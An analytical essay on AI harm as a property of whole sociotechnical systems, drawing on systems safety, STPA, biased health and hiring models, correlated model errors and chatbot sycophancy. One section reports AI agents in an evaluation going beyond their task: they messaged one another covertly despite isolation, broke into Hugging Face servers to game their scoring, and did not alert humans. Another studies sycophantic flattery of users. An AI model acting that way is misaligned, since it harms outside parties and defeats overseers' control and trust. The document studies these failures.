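In ordinary speech it is fair to say that someone always fails, if only the person who forgot to mention ferries, but different failures need different remedies. More reliable sensors could have given the lander the same false signals, and its software would have passed a test against its requirements. Engineers call such a test verification, and they call checking that the requirements are the right ones validation. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), neither usually captures how a complex system will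 behave in real use.

### Four combinations

Failure and harm can each occur without the other.

| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure** | Uber's automated car does not recognise a woman with a bicycle and kills her | Trial versions of ORES, which scores edits to Wikipedia, make errors that volunteers find and correct |
| **No failure** | A health-care algorithm predicts costs as designed, and sick Black patients miss out on extra help | Claude Code installs GPT-2 on a journalist's laptop, as she asked |

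ORES made mistakes, but Wikipedia's volunteers could audit the trial models, adjust their settings and relabel the training data. Kroll and colleagues attribute this to the arrangements around the model. They also cite research on organisations that stay safe with unreliable equipment because staff expect faults and look for them.

Failures can also be harmless through luck. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in temperatures colder than the rockets were designed for. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA had come to accept faults as normal when nothing visibly bad followed. A record of errors without harm can therefore mean either that the safeguards work or that the accident hasn't happened yet.

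When a case involves harm, it helps to ask whether the harm would remain if the model always met its specification. If Uber's system had recognised the woman and braked, she would probably have lived. But the system was not the only cause, since an alert safety driver might also have saved her. Uber relied on the driver as a backup, and people who merely watch a machine tend to become complacent and lose track of what it is doing.

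### Accidents in which no part has failed

Systems safety, a branch of engineering associated above all with Nancy Leveson of MIT, studies accidents that component failure does not explain. Older methods divide a system into components, estimate how often each one fails and combine the estimates. Leveson and Thomas say this works only if the components operate independently and behave the same way alone as they do together, there are no feedback loops, and interactions can be examined two at a time. They think these assumptions were close enough to the truth for older electromechanical equipment but are often false where software and people are involved.

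Suppose a triage tool, which ranks emergency patients by urgency, misses 5% of life-threatening cases, and a nurse working alone misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both will miss 0.5% of these cases. But a nurse who sees "not urgent" on the screen may look less carefully. If she misses 60% of the cases the tool missed, both will miss 3%. Testing the tool and the nurse separately would not reveal this sixfold increase.

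In a real case, a manufacturer calculated that a lithium-ion aircraft battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Engineers had designed a system to remove smoke from the aircraft in this situation, but it needed electrical power, and the malfunction also shut down the unit that supplied it.

For these reasons, systems safety treats safety as an emergent property, which Kroll and colleagues define as one that is simple to describe for the whole system but needlessly complicated or difficult to describe for its parts. The hazard on the ferry is obvious to anyone who considers the cars and the ferry together, but an engineer could study the anti-theft device for years without thinking of it. An emergent property in this sense can still depend entirely on the parts and their arrangement.

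Kroll and colleagues use "AI system" to mean a sociotechnical system, which includes the people, incentives and management around a model. They regard good scores on benchmarks for fairness, safety or alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) as necessary for responsible design but insufficient for safety. They use past disasters to identify organisational hazards, including constant haste, incentives that reward growth over caution, and a culture that punishes people for reporting bad news. Silicon Valley Bank's own risk model correctly showed in an internal stress test that rising interest rates would endanger the bank. The bank responded by changing the model's assumptions, and it collapsed about two and a half years later, after selling bonds at a loss.

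The diagnosis is more convincing than the evidence for the remedies. Kroll and colleagues say that the preconditions of disaster exist widely in the information technology industry. If so, most companies with these preconditions have had no disaster, so finding haste and bad incentives after an accident doesn't show how much they raise the odds of one. Organisational measures need testing as much as models do, since Kroll and colleagues also concede that the link between diverse teams and safety needs more empirical study, and that appointing a devil's advocate has had limited effects in experiments.

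### A hospital triage tool, step by step

System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method Rismani presented at the Stanford workshop, is meant to find such accidents before they happen. In a hypothetical emergency department, a tool reads a nurse's notes and a patient's vital signs and proposes an urgency level. The nurse accepts or changes the level, and doctors see the most urgent patients first.

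The analyst first lists the losses to prevent. Leveson and Thomas let this list include any loss that a stakeholder finds unacceptable. The hospital will list "a patient dies or suffers lasting injury", and a patients' group could add "a patient cannot get her urgency level reconsidered", which is a relational harm.

Also in the first step, the analyst identifies hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions and that the hospital can do something about. One might be "a patient with a life-threatening condition waits more than ten minutes for a doctor". "The tool underestimates urgency" would not qualify, because it describes a component and a cause. An analyst who started there could easily overlook delays unrelated to the tool. The analyst then turns the hazard into a safety constraint: such a patient must see a doctor within ten minutes,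 and if she does not, staff must notice and act.

The second step is to draw a diagram of control and feedback, which engineers call the control structure, with authority running from top to bottom. Managers set staffing levels and decide how nurses may use the tool. The tool proposes an urgency level, and the nurse sets it. Vital signs, waiting times and complaints provide feedback. Each controller acts on some picture of the situation, such as the nurse's belief about how ill the patient is, and accidents often happen because that picture is wrong. A critic of hospital power could use the same diagram to ask why complaints reach the managers but never the nurse who set the level.

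In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four ways.

| How a control action can be unsafe | Example in the emergency department |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes an action that safety requires | The nurse leaves a patient with sepsis in the ordinary queue |
| Someone takes an action that creates a hazard | On the tool's advice, the nurse gives the last monitored bed to a patient with a sprained wrist |
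| The action comes too early or too late | The nurse moves the patient with sepsis to the urgent queue after two hours |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | Staff stop checking a patient's blood pressure once the tool has marked her as stable |

The last step is to work out why each of these might happen. The patient with sepsis might stay in the ordinary queue because the tool misinterpreted the notes. She might have arrived in fair condition and then become worse without anyone entering new readings. Or the nurse might have raised her urgency level while a colleague's screen still showed the old one. The analyst also looks for cases where staff give the right instruction but it has no effect, for example because no doctor is free when the patient reaches the urgent queue. A tool that never erred would remove only the first of these four scenarios, so a hospital that responded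 to every death by asking the vendor for a better model would leave the other three in place.

STPA does not indicate which scenario is most likely. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random, so one cannot assign a probability to their failures as one can to a valve's. This is too pessimistic about a learned model in regular use. An evaluator can run the model on the records of 2,000 past emergencies at the hospital and count how many it misses. The count would help the hospital decide whether to spend money on the model or on another doctor, although it would not give the probability of a death.

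Leveson and Thomas also report that, in many comparisons, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, as well as some they missed, and took less time and money. Both helped develop STPA, so independent comparisons would be more persuasive.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm. Judging by signs of uncontrolled illness, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was. Because Black patients have less access to care, the health system spends less on them than on white patients with the same needs.

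SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides on the study, says the software is used on 70 million patients a year in the United States and describes its cost predictions as accurate. But even perfect predictions can cause harm. Suppose two patients are equally ill. One sees specialists regularly and will cost $9,000 next year. The other lives far from a clinic, often goes without treatment and will cost $5,000. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $7,000, a perfect forecast admits the first patient and excludes the second. A worse forecast might have admitted the second by accident, so removing the model's errors could make the exclusion more reliable.

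Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that remedying the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The hospital could instead predict illness, for example by counting chronic conditions. The two patients in the example would then get the same score if doctors had diagnosed both of them. But someone who seldom sees a doctor has fewer diagnoses on file as well as lower bills, so the new target could still underestimate her needs. The size of the remaining gap depends on how the hospital measures illness.

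A technical audit that only compared predicted costs with actual costs could have passed the algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they used a separate measure, patients' health, to compare Black and white patients with equal scores. Their audit measured the disparity and traced it to the choice of prediction target, which a vendor can change.

The social explanation accounts for the gap between cost and need. It implies that another vendor's software would have the same fault if it used spending as a measure of need, even if it ignored race and had a completely different design. It also suggests that white patients with poor access to care are disadvantaged, which an auditor could check. Under this explanation, a better target would still leave one harm in place, because patients who cannot get to a doctor would rank higher for the programme but have the same trouble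 getting ordinary care.

Kroll and colleagues attribute the case to poor risk perception, since the developers were explicitly worried about bias but did not see that their proxy concealed it. That description is reasonable, but it also suggests that concern about bias is not enough without the right measurement. The developers needed someone to ask whether cost meant the same thing for every patient, and someone to check the answer against health records.

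### The break-in at Hugging Face

Kroll and colleagues argue that safety depends on the whole system, and they also reject the idea of risk "from AI" itself, or from technology that nobody has built yet. They object most when talk of such risk distracts people from how components interact in real settings. This position works well for the health-care algorithm, which could only produce a score, but it is harder to apply to what happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

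OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when working as agents, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps. During the tests, agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. No human had directed them to do so. OpenAI described the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote METR's account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

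One can describe what the agents chose without assuming that they are conscious. They wrote out their reasoning before they acted, often considering an option and then accepting or rejecting it. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in the attack. According to Redwood Research's edition of the report, the agents were clearly instructed to use one specified flaw in a target program, and any other approach would count as a failure.

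METR found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them went on to write, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did, but one agent vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, and OpenAI quotes others that refused to join the attack. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did so.

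Most of the agents seem to have been trying to find out how OpenAI would score them. An automated analysis identified this aim in the reasoning of 97 out of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The agents already had a way to produce the answers but expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack could not improve their scores.

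The organisational conditions were also poor. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from these 198. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the specified way. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It also did not run its software for monitoring agents' reasoning on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

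In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board or the extent of the agents' communication, and the tests resumed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. Events like these are model failures without harm, though a later one may cause harm.

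Much of this supports Kroll and colleagues. Information about the danger existed in one part of the company but did not reach the people who needed it, as at NASA before the Challenger launch. The agents' collaboration is also a good example of emergence. METR judges that together they reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, so a test of one isolated agent would have underestimated the danger. The model's behavior also depended on its surroundings. In an evaluation OpenAI built afterwards, its tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

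But the conditions at OpenAI do not explain why the agents went looking for another company's servers. An ordinary program working through a fixed list of attacks on a fixed target would have stopped at the end of the list, even with impossible tasks and no monitoring. In STPA, the analyst lists the actions available to each controller. Here the agents went beyond the actions their designers had planned and crossed the boundary of the test. An analyst could have listed "an agent acts on systems outside the test" as a hazard, but judging how seriously to take it would have required studying the model's abilities and how it behaves when stuck.

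All three kinds of fault appear in this case. The agents' actions were wrong outputs when judged by their instructions. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training reinforced it. The reward therefore misspecified what OpenAI wanted. A model trained this way was unsafe in combination with the impossible tasks, the missing monitors and the agents' ability to communicate.

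Kroll and colleagues could reply that an organisation chose the rewards, so the model's tendencies were organisational in origin. That is true, but another company running the same weights under the same conditions would face the same behaviour, whatever its culture. The break-in would not have happened if the agents had always kept to their instructions. Good monitoring and a quick response could probably have prevented it too, so neither the model nor the organisation was the sole cause.

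Much more of the evidence about the agents than of the evidence about the company comes from outside investigators. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR gives a formal starting date of 26 June but says that nearly all the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI conducted its own investigation. Most of what is known about these matters comes from OpenAI.

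The evidence about the agents also has limits, and their motives are less well established than the instructions or the break-in. The investigators had too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the agents involved. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what caused its actions.

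Kroll and colleagues are right that the risk depended on the setting, but it is still worth asking what risk the model adds. OpenAI's response addresses both the setting and the model. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning, and it is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. The monitoring covers only tests that OpenAI runs, but the training, if it works, would also protect people who use the model without monitoring.

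## Tracing harm from a model's properties to people

Investigators could trace the break-in at Hugging Face through the agents' own transcripts, but most harms that people attribute to AI leave no such record. Someone who says that a hiring model shuts out good applicants, or that a chatbot damages friendships, is claiming a chain of causes from the model to somebody's life. Good evidence for one link in that chain is little evidence for the next.

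### Attribute, hazard and harm

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, describe this chain in terms from systems safety. An attribute is an observable property of a system or one of its components, such as the share of women whose loans a model approves. A criterion is the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable values of an attribute. An attribute that crosses this threshold can signal a hazard, which can lead to harm. They define harm as an adverse experience that people have once the system is in use.

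Suppose a bank's model approves 50% of men and 35% of women. A common American rule of thumb requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one. Here it is 70%, so the model violates the rule. This disparity harms someone only if the bank follows the model and a woman who deserved a loan goes without one, perhaps because no other lender would approve her.

Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures of whether an AI system respects an ethical principle, such as fairness or privacy, from 257 computing papers, most published between 2017 and 2023. Of these, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output, and 25.4% how users interact with the output (some measures fall into more than one group). Only 26.9% come with an explicit criterion. The team found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users experienced.

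The team also assigned each measure to a type of harm, though the resulting counts are less certain because they depend on the coders' reading of each paper. The team linked 205 measures to harms to society at large. All of them concern either the loss of information or damage to the environment, and none concerns the political or economic harms with which most critiques of power begin.

Many of what the review calls hazards, such as uneven error rates, describe a component, so an STPA analyst would list them only as possible causes of a hazard. On that view, tracing harm from a typical fairness score to a person also requires examining how the organisation acts on the component's behaviour.

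### Names on a résumé

Hiring bias is probably the harm for which researchers best understand the model's role. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave models real résumés from the information technology sector and changed only the names, so that the same person appeared to be Black or white, male or female. They also told the models not to discriminate, using four different wordings. When the prompt contained little other information, these instructions kept the groups' interview rates less than two percentage points apart.

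The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, despite the same instructions. The gap between Black and white candidates in Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, rose from 2 points to 11. When the prompt described Meta, three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

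All of these gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. A critic who expects hiring models to reproduce past employers' prejudices would have predicted the opposite. The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, so those phrases do not seem to explain the result.

The models' explanations did not help in finding the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A rejected applicant who won the right to see that reasoning would have read a plausible account of her qualifications. Critics who ask for explanations as a form of recourse need to consider that an explanation can hide bias that a comparison of paired résumés reveals.

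Karvonen and Marks went on to alter the models' internal activations. Let h be the list of activations at some point in the model, and let v be a list of the same length that points in the direction associated with race, scaled to length one. The dot product h·v, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, measures how far h extends in that direction. The simplest way to remove the association is

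h' = h − (h·v)v

which subtracts the part of h that lies along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

Suppose the activations have only two entries, and let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one (0.36 + 0.64 = 1). If a résumé with one name produces h = (2, 1), then h·v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and subtracting 2v gives h' = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). If the same résumé with another name produces (3.2, 2.6), its dot product with v is 4, and subtracting 4v = (2.4, 3.2) also gives (0.8, −0.6). The two résumés are identical at this point in the model, so later steps that use only these activations cannot treat them differently. In a real model, the activations have thousands of entries and a name may affect several directions, so the match is imperfect.

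In early trials, this operation severely impaired Google's Gemma-3 models. Karvonen and Marks therefore used a gentler version, which moves each activation's component along v to the midpoint between the two groups' averages rather than to zero. If those averages are 2 and 4 in the example, the midpoint is 3, and both résumés end up at (2.6, 1.8). They found the directions by comparing the two groups' average activations in a separate set of invented scenarios, and applied the change at every layer.

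The change reduced every gap to below 2.5 points, and most of them to below 1. It also slightly reduced the models' general ability. On a standard knowledge test, two of the four altered models lost less than half a point, while the worst affected, Gemma-3 12B, lost 3.7. The change requires access to the model's internals, so the provider can make it, but an employer who rents the model through a vendor's interface can't.

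A further test makes it more likely that the direction is related to race. The researchers removed the names and added membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white university, such as Georgetown. Models again favoured the candidates whose alumni group suggested they were Black. A college can also indicate prestige and region, so this result alone would be ambiguous. But the direction that the researchers had derived from the invented scenarios removed most of this gap too.

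None of this affects who sets the criteria for the job. Suppose an employer requires five years of unbroken employment. Among applicants, 60% of the men meet this requirement but only 40% of the women do, because more of the women have taken time off to raise children. The altered model will give the same answer to a man and a woman with identical résumés, but if equal numbers of men and women apply, it will still pass three men for every two women. It will also still apply the employer's top-10% rule.

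Karvonen and Marks's experiments establish a property of the model and a way to change it, but nobody can infer from them how many people of any group have lost a job. The tests involved no recruiters or real vacancies. They also left out detailed job descriptions, which real screening nearly always includes, and compared only two racial groups and two genders. If recruiters favored white candidates at interview, a model biased against white candidates might even narrow the gap among the people hired, as the biased tool did in the invented Court Y.

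### The same rejection from every employer

A tool can harm applicants through its errors even if it treats all groups alike. Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, so about three people are rejected by every employer. If all five employers use one model with identical errors, they all reject the same 20%, or 2,000 people.

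In both cases, each employer wrongly rejects 2,000 people, for a total of 10,000 mistakes. With independent errors, about 6,700 applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but nearly all of them are also offered an interview. With a shared model, all five employers wrongly reject the same 2,000 people, and the other 8,000 are never wrongly rejected. An auditor who examined one employer at a time would measure the same accuracy for all five in both cases.

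Bommasani and colleagues introduced this view of the problem, which they call outcome homogenisation, in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). It may result from what researchers call "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same algorithm or closely related ones.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did pairs of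 more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain.

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and compared the ratings with their own. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Errors in the human ratings may explain part of this correlation. If a person misjudges a résumé and two models both judge it correctly, both models appear to make the same error.

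A similar problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The error is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who know nothing and guess independently around 50% will both be too low when the event happens and too high when it does not. If half of the events happen and the guesses have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86. The reported figures are therefore weak evidence that the models reason in similar ways.

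The opposite assumption, that copies of one model make identical errors, is also too strong. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model answered 50 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.68 (0.59 for Llama models and 0.83 for Mistral models), so ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

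To apply the figure of 0.68 to the example of the five employers, suppose that all five tools give the same answer for 68% of applicants and err independently for the rest. About 13.6% of qualified applicants would then be rejected by all five. A different assumption about how the errors cluster, with the same correlation between each pair of tools, gives about 10%. Both results are well below 20% but more than 300 times the figure for independent errors. However, the 0.68 figure comes from forecasting rather than hiring, and employers who give the same model different rubrics may get less similar decisions.

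Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market to estimate the effect of such correlations. In one simulation, 20 employers with the same vacancy each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants received no interview when each employer ranked them using a randomly chosen language model, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of the people without interviews were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20% figure does not measure wrongful exclusion.

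A second simulation complicates the case against monoculture. In it, 30 employers each hired one of 60 applicants, so a shared model could change who was hired and where, but not how many. Applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when every employer used the same model, because favoured applicants received many offers and could choose. Sending out many applications also brought less advantage, which would help people with little time to apply. With random rankings, someone who applied to 30 employers was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, but with a shared model they were only about twice as likely.

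The average satisfaction in this simulation covers only the applicants who were hired, not the 30 who weren't. The simulation also covers a single round of hiring, so it can't show whether the same people are rejected again the next year. If employers rank applicants differently, an applicant whom one set of employers has undervalued may do better with the next, but if they share a model, she may stay out of work until her résumé or the model changes. Critics of monoculture are most concerned about this repeated rejection, and studying it requires a simulation with repeated rounds or, better, records of real careers.

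Employers can lose too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can make employers' decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than the alternative for any one of them, because a second employer with its own method might find a good candidate whom the first overlooked. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, the best applicants were indeed least likely to find a job when all employers used the same randomly chosen language model. But employers did best with the newest models from several companies, whose greater accuracy outweighed their more similar errors.

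The evidence for the technical link in this chain is fairly strong, since three studies with different methods all find that models' errors overlap, although one overstates how much. Evidence for the social link is mostly missing. To estimate how many people a shared model excludes, a researcher would need to know which employers in a town use which model, what instructions they give it, and who applies to several of those employers. Vendors and employers have parts of this information, but an evaluator cannot get it by testing models.

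### Chatbots that take the user's side

Hiring tools affect people through an organisation, while a chatbot that gives personal advice affects its user directly, which makes experiments easier. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it agrees with its users or flatters them without good reason. Stanford (2026) gives the example of someone who asked whether it was wrong to have told a girlfriend for two years, falsely, that they were unemployed. The model called the behaviour "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

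Training on human approval can produce such answers without anyone intending it. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose. Under the usual formula, an answer that scores 0.5 higher than another wins about 62% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers, while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour.

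In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a chatbot agree more often with users' false beliefs. An idealised version of the training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a chatbot originally agrees with a false belief 40% of the time and otherwise corrects it, and agreeing answers score 0.5 higher because people prefer them in 62% of comparisons. Training raises the share of agreeing answers to 52% with β = 1 and to 75% with β = 3.

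Under weak training, such an increase requires agreeing answers to score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can have a large influence, so the average alone is not enough to predict the outcome. Training has little to amplify in a chatbot that almost never agreed with false beliefs beforehand. In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common and that behaviour changed in every set-up they tried. They also derive a penalty on agreement that would prevent the increase while changing the rest of the training as little as possible.

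Their mathematics explains how sycophancy can grow, but a different kind of study is needed to measure how common it is and how it affects people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts and report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

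That last figure does not by itself separate flattery from poor judgement. Reddit users had judged every poster in the sample to be in the wrong, so random verdicts, split evenly, would have favoured half of them. Separating the two would also require knowing how often the models condemn posters whom Reddit users acquitted. The results for open-ended requests for advice avoid this problem, but they count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done, which for a typical model were 885 out of 3,027. Cheng and colleagues report that other ways of counting gave the same pattern. According to the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the tests took place between March and August 2025, and companies have since replaced most of the models.

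The experiments with people are more informative. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. Afterwards, people who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the other group, and were about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a single reply. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI did not reduce the effects.

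These experiments also provide some evidence about dependence. In the live conversations, participants rated the approving chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. If the people whose ratings companies use in training share this preference, they will give higher scores to answers that agree with the user, which is the condition Shapira and colleagues identified. Outsiders can't check this without access to the companies' ratings.

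Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their studies with people had no neutral chatbot for comparison. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot, which could have made people doubt themselves and want to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, suggests that the missing comparison matters. In one of its experiments, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. Those outcomes differ from feeling in the right or wanting to apologise, so the result does not contradict the earlier one, but it leaves open how much flattery alone can do in a single conversation.

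Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study in which they assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social contacts afterwards than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with other people. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family, which is closer to dependence than saying they would use a chatbot again. When 500 other people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

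These results do not support claims about society, for example that chatbots are making people lonelier or more selfish. Participants reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. As an additional check, Cheng and colleagues had participants write to the other person. Among those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the rest. But the researchers did not ask the other person how the relationship went afterwards.

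Less willingness to apologise may also not always be a harm. The written dilemmas came from people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, so an apology was probably due. In the live conversations, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts and heard only one side, so some participants may have been right to refuse an apology.

The effect on society also depends on what a chatbot replaces. Friends take sides too, and replies had much the same influence when participants believed a person had written them. A sycophantic chatbot may change little for someone who would otherwise have asked a loyal friend who always agrees with her, but a great deal for someone who would have asked a blunt sister or talked directly to the person she had quarrelled with. Average effects from an experiment can't establish the effect on society, because the researchers chose who talked to a chatbot and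 about what, while in ordinary life people choose for themselves.

### Evidence for each link

The three cases divide the work between technical and social research in much the same way, although the gaps are in different places.

| Case | Needs technical evidence | Needs social evidence | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names on a résumé | Whether a changed name changes the model's answer, and which internal direction is responsible | Whether recruiters follow the answer, and who gets the job | How many applicants have lost work because of it |
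| Shared errors | How often different models, or copies of one model, make the same mistake | Which employers use the same model, and who applies to them | That the same people stay out of work for years |
| Sycophantic chatbots | Whether training rewards agreement, and how often models affirm bad conduct | What users then do, and how it affects the other person | Any change in friendship, divorce or loneliness across a country |

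Deciding whether an attribute is a hazard takes both kinds of evidence, as the 11-point gap in Mistral's interview rates shows. If an employer interviews 61% of one group and 50% of the other, the lower rate is 82% of the higher, which passes the four-fifths rule that the bank's model violated. If a more selective employer interviews 21% and 10%, the lower rate is only 48% of the higher, and the same gap fails. An evaluator can measure the gap, but the employer's selectivity depends on how many people apply and how many it wants to interview. Somebody also has to judge whether four fifths is the right threshold, because measurement can't settle that.

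A provider can act on an attribute before there is evidence of harm. Karvonen and Marks's method nearly eliminates an unjustified difference with little loss of performance in most of the models they altered, so a provider has good reason to use it even if nobody counts the applicants affected. Stronger measures need evidence for more of the chain from model to harm. For example, a law that required neighbouring employers to use different models might reduce accuracy and some of the benefits that Kim and colleagues found for applicants. Legislators would first want evidence that shared models keep the same people out of work, and an estimate of how much using different models would reduce this, since different models' errors also overlap.

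Researchers could test some of the conjectures directly. An employer with many vacancies could randomly assign half to an altered model and half to the original, and record who is hired as well as whom the model recommends. To study shared errors, a public employment service could follow jobseekers who agree to share their applications, and compare towns where most employers use one vendor with towns where they use several. To study chatbots' effects, researchers could recruit both parties to a conflict, give a chatbot to only one, and ask the other a few months later whether they had received an apology.

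## What a measured capability says about risk

Estimating a risk means judging how likely a harm is when it may never happen, and a test result is often the only firm evidence. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) mentions a test of practical virology problems on which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. A government wants to know how much likelier this makes a deliberate epidemic, and that depends on everything else an attacker would have to do.

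### A chain of probabilities

When a harm requires several steps, its probability is a product of conditional probabilities, each of which gives the chance of one step if the earlier ones have succeeded. For someone who wants to start an epidemic, a simplified version of the risk is

risk = P(plan) × P(produce, given a plan) × P(spread, given a product) × severity

The attacker has to work out a plan, produce the pathogen and spread it. The probabilities in the table are invented.

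| What a model changes | Plan | Produce | Spread | Chance that all three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25% |
| Planning becomes easier | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45% |
| Spreading becomes easier | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5% |

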